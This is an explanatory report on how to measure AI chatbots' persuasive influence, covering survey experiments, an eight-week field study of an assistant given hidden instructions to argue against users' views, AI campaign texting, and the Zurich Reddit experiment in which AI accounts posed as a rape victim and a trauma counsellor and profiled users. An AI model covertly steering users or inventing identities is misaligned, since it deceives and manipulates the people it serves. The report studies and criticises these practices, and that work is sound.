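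The correlations compare groups rather than individuals, so they do not rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. But a ranking of models by their effect on opinion may be a poor guide to which model would gather the most signatures. Signing a petition and giving up a few pence also require little of people, and neither study shows whether a chatbot could influence a more demanding action.

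### Paid attention

Survey participants read what a chatbot writes partly because they are paid to. In AISI's 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. This suggests they found the conversation interesting, although they had already signed up for a study and set aside the time.

A designer can check how much payment matters by offering the same conversation to people outside the survey and counting how many accept. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a chat with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Recruiting people is therefore a large obstacle even when the chatbot is persuasive. The tenfold gap that Velez and colleagues found between an open conversation and eight weeks of ordinary use is consistent with this.

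Researchers cannot correct for this with a standard discount. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's survey effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, and none of the estimates concerned chatbots.

### Guessing what researchers want

Participants may work out that the researchers expect them to change their minds, and give a higher rating to be helpful. Economists and psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect. The World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* describes a check that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used in seven online experiments with 19,000 people. In this check, researchers tell one randomly chosen group that they expect answers to move one way, and tell another group that they expect the opposite.

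In the wind-farm study, the ministry might tell some people that it expects opposition to rise and others that it expects opposition to fall. After the persuasive chat, average opposition might be 59 in the first group and 57 in the second. After the neutral chat, it might be 52 and 51. The chatbot's effect would lie between 57 − 52 = 5 points and 59 − 51 = 8 points, assuming that people's own guesses about what the ministry expects affect their answers less than these hints do.

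Published checks have found little sign of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling people what the researchers expected did not change the results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 people on Prolific, the recruitment site that AISI also uses. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

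The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a less reassuring explanation from a critic named Sood, that the hints may have had no effect because nobody read them. The Prolific experiments are partial evidence against this, since the hints did change what people believed the hypothesis was. But someone who has just spent ten minutes in a conversation may be more attentive and more eager to please than someone clicking through a questionnaire.

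The check is also harder to use in a persuasion study. Telling people that the ministry expects opposition to rise may reveal the chatbot's purpose, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing this purpose makes a chatbot less persuasive. A follow-up months later avoids this problem. AI's effect was still detectable after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to be trying to please researchers after that long. But most of the effect had faded by then, so a desire to please could still have inflated the original result.

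### Who joins a panel

People who take surveys for money may respond to chatbots differently from people who never would. Many participants in the expert-persuader study also took part in several sessions. AI beat the human persuaders even in participants' first session, and significantly so in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by traits such as age and politics. This is good evidence that AI's advantage is not limited to one kind of participant, but it does not show that the public as a whole would move by 13.9 points.

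Researchers can repeat the experiment with a sample that matches the population. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative US samples, on the Ukraine war and immigration. In the first, a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters by email instead of using a survey panel, and a single open conversation still had a large effect. Both results make it less likely that AI persuasion works only on professional survey-takers. But a sample matched on age, sex and politics still consists of people who were more willing to talk to a chatbot than those who declined.

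Dropouts can also distort the comparison, especially if a persuasive chatbot annoys some people into leaving. In AISI's 2025 experiments, 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left after assignment. When the researchers assumed that these people had kept their original opinions, the results were nearly the same. In the expert-persuader study, dropout rates differed between groups, so the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have shifted the result and found that AI was still more persuasive.

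### No one argues back

In a real dispute about wind farms, people would hear from neighbours, newspapers and the other campaign. In most survey experiments, participants hear only one side. The ministry could give some participants a second conversation with a chatbot that argues the opposite case, and vary which conversation comes first.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them, or gave a balanced view. Opinions changed for 59% of those who met constant disagreement and 31% of those who got a balanced view. Hearing both sides may weaken persuasion considerably, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study also counted any change of opinion and had no neutral chat for comparison, so some people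 might have changed their answers anyway. It also tested a single balanced chatbot rather than two determined opponents.

### Measuring minutes later

Researchers usually ask for the final ratings as soon as the conversation ends, when the arguments are freshest. To measure whether the effect lasts, they need to contact people again. A month after AISI's first 2025 experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after a conversation. In the expert-persuader study, about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

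These figures come from studies with different topics, models and participants, so they do not form a single curve. Even within one study, how much of the effect remains can depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that, five weeks after a conversation about immigration, 57% of the shift remained on a scale averaging three questions. But the rise in the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for undocumented students fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, less than 40% of the original effect. The ministry should choose its main measure before the follow-up, so that it cannot pick whichever makes the effect look more or less lasting.

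### Issues people know little about

Researchers sometimes choose topics on which people are easy to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took 60 issues from the AISI pool, and even the least persuasive of them ranked above about two-thirds of that pool. This choice made sense for testing a disclosure notice, which can reduce persuasion only if some occurs. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Neither result should be generalized to political issues as a whole.

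Survey experiments can check whether AI persuades people only on unfamiliar issues by including familiar ones and measuring what participants already know. In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), AI increased the share of people on its side by 13.6 percentage points on the minimum wage and 20.3 points on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, so people can be persuaded even on familiar issues. Opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, conversations with chatbots moved ratings of the 2024 US presidential candidates by only about 2 to 4 points out of 100.

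AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with prior knowledge. It was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The ministry should therefore report its results separately for people with low and high knowledge of wind power.

### Comparisons, safeguards and mechanisms

Most of these problems matter less when researchers compare versions of the same conversation. If payment makes everyone more attentive, it raises the measured effect of every model, and the ranking may still be correct. Chen and colleagues compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. The study also included a campaign video, which moved opinion on tuition fees by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for AI. A government can use such a ranking of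 models to decide which to examine first.

Rankings and explanations still need regular retesting, because a finding about one set of models may not hold for the next. In AISI's experiments, the instruction that worked best told chatbots to focus on information. Chen and colleagues gave their chatbots the same instruction, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

The design is also well suited to testing safeguards, because researchers can show a warning to randomly chosen participants and keep everything else the same. Orchinik and Rand's short warning roughly halved persuasion without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI. Had trust fallen sharply, a government might have judged the warning to do more harm than good. The experiment needed only conversations of a few exchanges with people who had agreed to take part.

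Random assignment can also show why a model persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI beat the debaters because it produced so much material, so they limited some AI models to a debater's message length and writing speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed because it changed both, but it suggests that a limit on how much a campaign chatbot may write is worth testing.

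## Measuring influence in ordinary use

Psychologists have known for more than 60 years that persuasion looks stronger in the laboratory than outside it. Experiments often changed people's attitudes, while surveys of ordinary audiences found that the mass media changed very few. In 1959, Carl Hovland argued that one reason was that people in an experiment have to listen, whereas people at home choose what to hear and often choose what they already agree with. In 2010, Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit found a similar gap between the effects of survey experiments and those of real news coverage of the same subjects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and their best estimate of its average persuasive effect in a general election was zero.

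Official messages can fail in the same way. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a campaign in the Houston area targeted about 148,000 conservative voters who were likely to distrust elections. Roughly half, randomly chosen, received videos, texts, television spots, display ads and postcards about how officials protect the vote. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, Thad Kousser and colleagues found no rise in turnout or in general confidence in elections, although similar messages had produced large effects in survey experiments. Trust in postal voting may have risen a little. In survey research, Uribe, at the University of California San Diego, found that election-security videos raised trust even when unverified claims of fraud followed them, but the effect was gone a week later.

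### Reach and effect

The average change in public opinion is the share of people reached times the average effect on them, so a less persuasive chatbot can shift opinion more if it reaches more people. A chatbot that moves people by 10 points but reaches 1% of the public shifts average opinion by 0.1 points, while one that moves people by 2 points but reaches 40% shifts it by 0.8 points.

Reach also varies more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. A government that relies on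 survey experiments alone learns about persuasiveness but not reach.

A communications regulator might want to know how far the owner of a popular chatbot could turn its users against a national identity card by quietly changing the chatbot's instructions. The regulator would need to know how often the chatbot could bring up identity cards without seeming odd, and how many users would change their minds when it did.

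### The eight-week chatbot experiment

Velez and colleagues measured both factors in one study. In the summer of 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a new AI assistant. Of those, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers had built the assistant themselves so that they could change its instructions for some users and not others. It had web search, a voice mode and other features of commercial products, and people who already used AI could transfer their preferences from their old assistant.

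For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip, and did not bring up basic income. They wanted people to know the assistant before it tried to persuade them, since people may be more open to an assistant they trust than to an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

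The researchers then sorted 3,160 active participants into blocks of 20 people with similar views and habits, and assigned the people in each block at random to three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the ordinary assistant.
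- The open-conversation group (632 people) also had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from full ethics review. The researchers chose basic income as the topic partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

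Even so, the assistant seldom had an opportunity to mention basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Partway through, the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story, which raised the share of the group that encountered the topic to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. All three groups saw the additions, so the comparison between them remained fair. But the 60% does not estimate exposure in ordinary use, which would probably be lower, especially if people were not paid to have ten conversations a week.

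The final survey reached 81% of participants, with almost the same rate in each group. The researchers averaged participants' answers to three questions about basic income into one index.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude towards the side argued (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, counted as a vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
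| Rise in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in the feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval starts at zero, and none of seven weekly surveys detected an effect or showed one building up. The top of the interval, 0.07 SD, matters more to a regulator because it rules out anything close to the effect of an open conversation. The vote measure is less reassuring because its interval reaches 3.7 points, which would be enough to decide a close referendum.

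Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each about 0.11 SD lower. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would therefore lose business by persuading users covertly, and would lose more if it persuaded them more forcefully. This is plausible, but the stealth group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did, and there was no detectable drop in how much they used it. People who say they would rather stop using a product may continue if their work or their phone depends on it.

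The researchers cancelled the later follow-up survey, so nobody knows how the tenfold gap would have changed over time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders, about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, about 0.05 SD would remain, close to the stealth effect. A year of continued stealth persuasion by a company might then have as much effect as one open conversation held months earlier.

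### The effect on the people reached

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to the stealth assistant, including people to whom it never mentioned basic income. This is the right figure for the regulator's question about the chatbot's owner, because an owner can change the instructions but cannot choose what users talk about. The regulator would also want to know whether the effect is so small because the topic rarely came up or because the argument was weak.

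The complier effect helps to separate the two. A mention of basic income did not always amount to an argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged. The researchers therefore counted people as reached only if the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised this share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by the rise in delivery gives the effect on those reached:

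0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 95% interval for this figure runs from about zero to 0.14. The calculation assumes that assignment changed opinions only through counted conversations. If hedged mentions also changed opinions, the true effect of a counted conversation was smaller.

Even the people whom the stealth assistant reached moved only about a fifth as much as those who had an open conversation. Roughly half the group got the message, so rarity accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and the message's weaker effect on those who got it accounts for the other factor of about five. Velez and colleagues rightly stress in their abstract that a chatbot cannot force users into an open persuasive conversation. But by this arithmetic, a company that doubled its reach and changed nothing else would still fall far short of 0.36 SD.

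One likely reason is that the stealth arguments were short asides in conversations about something else. Another is that the survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a stealth argument might have come weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents who'd had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average stealth effect was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 SD for those reached. With a seven-day window, the average effect was 0.06 SD. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the people in it chose what to talk about, so it only weakly suggests that the effect fades within days.

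More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. The researchers ran each person's earlier conversations through the stealth instructions to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the top third were no more persuaded. But the confidence interval on this comparison is wide relative to an effect of 0.034 SD, so the study could have missed a substantial effect of repetition.

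An assistant's influence may also depend on which side it argues. People who opposed basic income moved by 0.057 SD when the assistant argued for it, while supporters moved by 0.022 SD when it argued against it. The assistant worked in arguments for the policy more easily, and it often conceded the policy's benefits before arguing against it. In open conversations, however, it moved supporters more than opponents. A regulator should therefore test both sides of an issue in ordinary use, even if a survey experiment has already shown which side is more persuasive.

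### How many people a field experiment needs

Small effects need very large samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an effect of 0.36 SD, the formula gives about 120 people per group. For 0.034 SD, it gives more than 13,000, because an effect about ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many people.

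This is an ethical problem as well as a practical one, since one of those groups has to receive eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The best way to reduce the number of participants is to measure people's opinions several times before the experiment starts. If these earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, the required sample shrinks to 1 − R² of its original size.

Several earlier measurements work better than one because any single answer is partly noise, since someone may be distracted that week or misread a question. Suppose two answers from the same person, given weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.7. One earlier answer would then predict 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the final one, and the experiment would need about 6,900 people per group instead of about 13,600. The average of six earlier answers would predict about 65% if the noise in each were independent,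 and the experiment would need about 4,700 people per group.

Velez and colleagues did better than that. They used six earlier measures of each person's view of basic income and reduced the noise further by averaging three questions in their final index. The standard error of their estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, was 0.018 SD. A plain comparison of the same 2,566 people, with an index whose SD was 1, would have had a standard error of about 0.04. Because precision depends on the square root of the sample size, a plain comparison would have needed nearly five times as many people to match theirs. With noise reduced this much, about 2,800 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD.

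The final survey included only 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the comparison group, so the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect this small. A repeat could easily detect no effect without contradicting the first result. The regulator should look at how the two intervals overlap before deciding that the studies disagree.

A larger comparison group can also reduce the number of people exposed. With 2,000 people using the persuasive chatbot and about 4,700 in the comparison group, the identity-card study could be as precise as with 2,800 in each. The total would rise from 5,600 to about 6,700, but 800 fewer people would receive hidden arguments. Velez and colleagues used a version of this design. Their open-conversation group had the same ordinary assistant as the control group until the final survey, so the two groups together could serve as the comparison.

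One drawback of repeated questions is that someone who answers a question about identity cards every week may start to notice whenever the chatbot mentions the cards. The eight-week study mixed its weekly question on basic income with questions about other policies, which makes the topic less obvious. The regulator could go further by asking most of its questions before the persuasion begins and running only one or two surveys during it to check for harm.

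### What it costs to change one mind

A campaign chatbot can start a conversation, but it still has to get people to reply. Chen and colleagues built a framework around this problem, using political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They combined the two steps by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance that doing so changes that person's mind.

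They applied this to chatbots and video advertisements. In their first survey experiment, each still raised support for lower tuition fees for undocumented students by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. They assumed chatbots would keep the full 5 points in the real world. For advertisements, which people often ignore, they assumed only 1% of the effect would remain. This was the lowest estimate from their 12 experts, and the median was 14%. The last column below shows their calculation with 14% for every method.

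| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter | The same, if 14% of every effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

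The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on discounting advertisements by 99% and chatbots not at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be wrong in both directions. Some difference is reasonable, since people who choose to chat are presumably paying attention, whereas an advertisement can play when nobody is watching. But nobody has measured the right discount for chatbots.

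The estimated cost per persuaded voter changes less with newer models than with the share of an advertisement's effect assumed to survive. The estimates treat chatbots and campaign videos as equally persuasive, but in a later comparison, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same tuition question. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, chatbots would cost a third less per persuaded voter. Raising the surviving share of an advertisement's effect from 1% to 14% cuts its cost per persuaded voter from $100 to about $7.

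The number of people a campaign can reach also limits how many votes it can gain. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The paid Meta advertisement had a response rate under 1%. At that rate, an advertisement shown to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers suggest this estimate may be too high, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to most other advertisers.

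Economists use a related measure called the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of the people reached changed their minds out of those who still could. Its formula is

persuasion rate = (change in the share who agree ÷ change in the share reached) × 1 ÷ (1 − share who would have agreed anyway)

Suppose the chatbot's new instructions reached half its users and raised opposition to identity cards from 40% to 41%. Dividing the increase by the share of users reached gives 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. Dividing that by the 60% who did not already oppose the cards gives a persuasion rate of 3.3%. The regulator can use this rate to compare the chatbot with a television channel or a leaflet that reached a different share of a different population.

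A persuasion rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how many people the message reached. *Blameocracy (2025)*, a study of political rhetoric and donations, estimated that blaming opponents had a persuasion rate of 0.94%, assuming the rhetoric could have reached everyone in a county. If it reached only a tenth of them, the rate would be about 9.45%. A chatbot's records can remove most of this uncertainty because they show which users received which arguments.

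### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. Their conclusion is well supported as a warning against treating survey results as forecasts. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose survey results are among the largest, also accept that long text conversations are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid.

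The eight-week study is weaker evidence about the maximum influence AI could have. It tested one issue, which the researchers picked because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, which also came up less often on their platform. Immigration featured in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Subjects that people often ask chatbots about, such as their health or what to buy, would give AI many more chances to influence them.

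The researchers also kept the assistant's instructions restrained so that it would avoid suspicion. An owner less concerned about suspicion could have it argue at greater length. To estimate how people might react to open persuasion, the researchers used a model that predicts which replies users prefer. Openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower than stealth replies to the same messages. This is evidence that more forceful persuasion makes replies less appealing, but a predicted preference does not show that users would leave.

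The researchers also did not train their models to persuade. In the AI Security Institute's survey experiments, such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. If it worked equally well on brief asides, it would raise the stealth effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. Changing the sources a chatbot draws on might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not test this.

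A more serious reply is that chatbots have large audiences. An intention-to-treat effect applies to everyone who uses the altered chatbot, so even a very small effect can change many votes. If 20 million voters use a chatbot and its instructions change the votes of 1% of them, that is 200,000 votes. The true effect could easily be zero rather than the estimated 1%, and the estimate comes from people whom researchers paid to hold ten conversations a week. But Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives. For now, few conversations with chatbots are political. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

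Campaigns avoid the shortage of opportunities for influence by texting voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of American campaigns were using chatbots to text with voters, and that some systems handled thousands of conversations a day. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI system to text voters identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

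KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reported that the system messaged more than 1 million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. That is about 1% of those contacted, similar to the response to the paid advertisement on Meta's platforms. If each conversation had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the effort would have gained about 500 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so this would not have changed the result of her race, but it could in a closer one. People in the industry disagree about how far the response could grow. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some said AI would be revolutionary for campaigns, while others called political texts an annoying tool that AI would not improve.

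These cases need different monitoring. For a campaign that texts voters, the survey result may fairly reflect the effect on people who reply, so the regulator mainly needs to track how many do. For a chatbot that brings up politics only when a conversation provides an opportunity, a survey would greatly overestimate both reach and effect, but the audience may be enormous. The regulator could have auditors ask the chatbot the same ordinary questions every week and check whether politics starts to appear in the answers. This would measure how often a message could reach users, without exposing any of them to it.

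### Other ways to study ordinary use

Building an assistant gives researchers full control, but it is expensive and participants have to give up the product they normally use. The regulator has other ways to run a field experiment with people who have agreed to take part.

A browser extension is a small program that participants install to change what they see on a website. For the identity-card study, it could add a paragraph to a commercial chatbot's replies for a random half of participants and record how often it did so. This would measure reach on the product people really use, and anyone could leave the study by removing the extension. The chatbot's company would not have to cooperate, although its terms of service might forbid such changes. The extension would miss conversations on phone apps, and people willing to install a government's software on their computer are probably more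 trusting than most. It should record as little as possible, since a chatbot's history can include medical questions and other people's names.

A partnership with the company would remove most of these technical limits. The company could ask users for consent, change the AI's instructions for a random share of those who agree, and cover every device. At that scale, even an effect of 0.034 SD would be easy to detect. But the study's independence would be difficult to secure, because the company would be testing the abuse of its own product and would control both the records and access to them. Before the study starts, the regulator would need written rights to obtain the exposure data and to publish whatever it finds. The regulator would also have to decide who must undo the harm if the instructions do change people's minds, since the company, unlike a university, will keep interacting with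 them afterwards.

A regulator can sometimes measure a chatbot's influence without altering the chatbot. In an encouragement design, researchers offer a random half of participants a reason to use an existing tool, such as a free subscription, and leave the other half alone. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of the encouragement. Dividing that effect by the rise in use gives the complier effect, which is the tool's average effect on people who used it because of the encouragement. Participants receive only arguments that the tool was already giving the public, which makes consent and debriefing much simpler. The method can show how a chatbot affects opinion today, but it can't show how much influence the owner could gain by altering it.

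Encouragement also dilutes the effect. If the offer raises use by 20 percentage points and the tool shifts those extra users' opinions by 0.1 SD, the difference between the two halves is 0.02 SD. By the formula above, detecting it takes about 39,000 people in each half, or about 8,000 with baseline measures as good as those in the eight-week study. The subscription must also affect opinions only through use of the chatbot, but people who receive a gift from the government may think better of its identity card regardless of what the chatbot tells them.

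The regulator could also study messages that a campaign is sending anyway, if the campaign chooses at random whom to contact. Voter files in the United States record who voted, so researchers can measure turnout for everyone without a survey. Vote Forward's volunteers write letters to voters. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* found that one type of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and that another had an effect too small to interpret. People in the second letter's study group already had a turnout rate of 69%, compared with 33% for the first, which left less room for an increase. The study was not designed to measure whom people voted for. Detecting turnout effects this small requires large samples, and Vote Forward's *2025 Results* reports letters to 251,078 voters for one state election.

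Real outreach can also reveal effects that a survey would miss. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterm elections. Telling people that both parties oversee the voting process raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. A survey experiment that measured only trust would have found the gain but missed the drop in turnout. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote.

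People who receive a campaign's letters have not agreed to be in an experiment, even if they agree to a later survey. Under the "spheres of ethics" argument, the campaign can take responsibility for the letters only as long as the regulator does not ask for a stronger letter or a different target.

Leaving some voters out of an AI text campaign at random would not work as a way to measure its influence. If 1% of people reply and the conversation persuades 5% of them, support among everyone texted rises by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that would take more than 15 million people in each group, assuming support is near 50%. The campaign could instead randomly assign people after they reply, half to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that only answers practical questions, such as where to vote. With 5,000 people in each half, a follow-up survey that everyone answered could detect a difference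 of about 3 percentage points. Because only people who had replied would enter the study, the chatbot could explain it and ask for their consent before saying anything else.

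## Experiments on people who never agreed

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran the best-known covert study of AI persuasion without asking anyone for consent. The team used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Members post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they publicly award it a "delta", after the symbol for change.

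### The Reddit experiment

The team described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* A computer assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version read only the post. The personalised version also received another AI model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The team had trained the community-aligned version on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a knockout contest, and the team posted the winner from one of its accounts. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

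The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch reported that some of them posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model coded the comments, and the researchers checked 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors.

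According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team's instructions for its profiling model also stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although the users had done neither.

### How the matter ended

A Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. The Reddit study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation (Washington Post, 2025). The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). In their abstract, they nevertheless stated that the committee had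 approved the study. The moderators also complained that the team had added personalisation without asking for a new review.

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Members of the forum learned of it 40 days later, when the moderators published an account of it. By then the moderators had complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. The university replied that it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. But it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

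The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before an experiment starts. But the university distanced itself from the study, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students had taken part (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). In mid-2025, the university's internal inquiry and Reddit's demands were still unresolved, and Zurich's data protection commissioner had not yet determined whether to investigate the university or individuals. None of the three appears to have announced an outcome since.

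The decision not to publish meant that other researchers could not check the full paper, even though news reports had already spread the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

### The researchers' defence

People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want someone to argue with them, and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. A member who receives a good counterargument has therefore got what they asked for, whoever wrote it. This is a fair defence of the arguments but not of the invented personal stories. Readers can judge for themselves whether higher pay for physics teachers would cause resentment in the staff room, but they have to take a stranger's story of abuse on trust. The forum also banned AI-generated comments, so members had reason to believe they were talking to people. Members who invited disagreement had not thereby agreed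 to let software guess their ethnicity.

The harm to each person also looked small, but a false identity can do harm even when the comment's position is harmless. A typical AI comment had 226 words and appeared in public, where anyone could answer it. In a report archived by the AI Incident Database, the researchers argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Even if that is true, someone who posts about sexual violence may confide in a supposed fellow survivor, and the researchers, who checked each comment, let that persona through. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study couldn't be called low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

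The team did not report measuring distress, so nobody knows how many people the experiment upset. The damage to the forum is easier to see. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A loss of trust would affect everyone who uses the forum, including people who never received an AI reply.

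The researchers could also argue that hostile actors can run the same kind of accounts and will neither ask permission nor report what they find. This is a strong reason to study the problem but a weak reason to add to it, since the team's 1,783 comments came on top of what propagandists were already posting. The "spheres of ethics" argument does not justify the comments either, because no independent partner would have posted them anyway. Researchers can learn something without posting. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, a method that can compare arguments but cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

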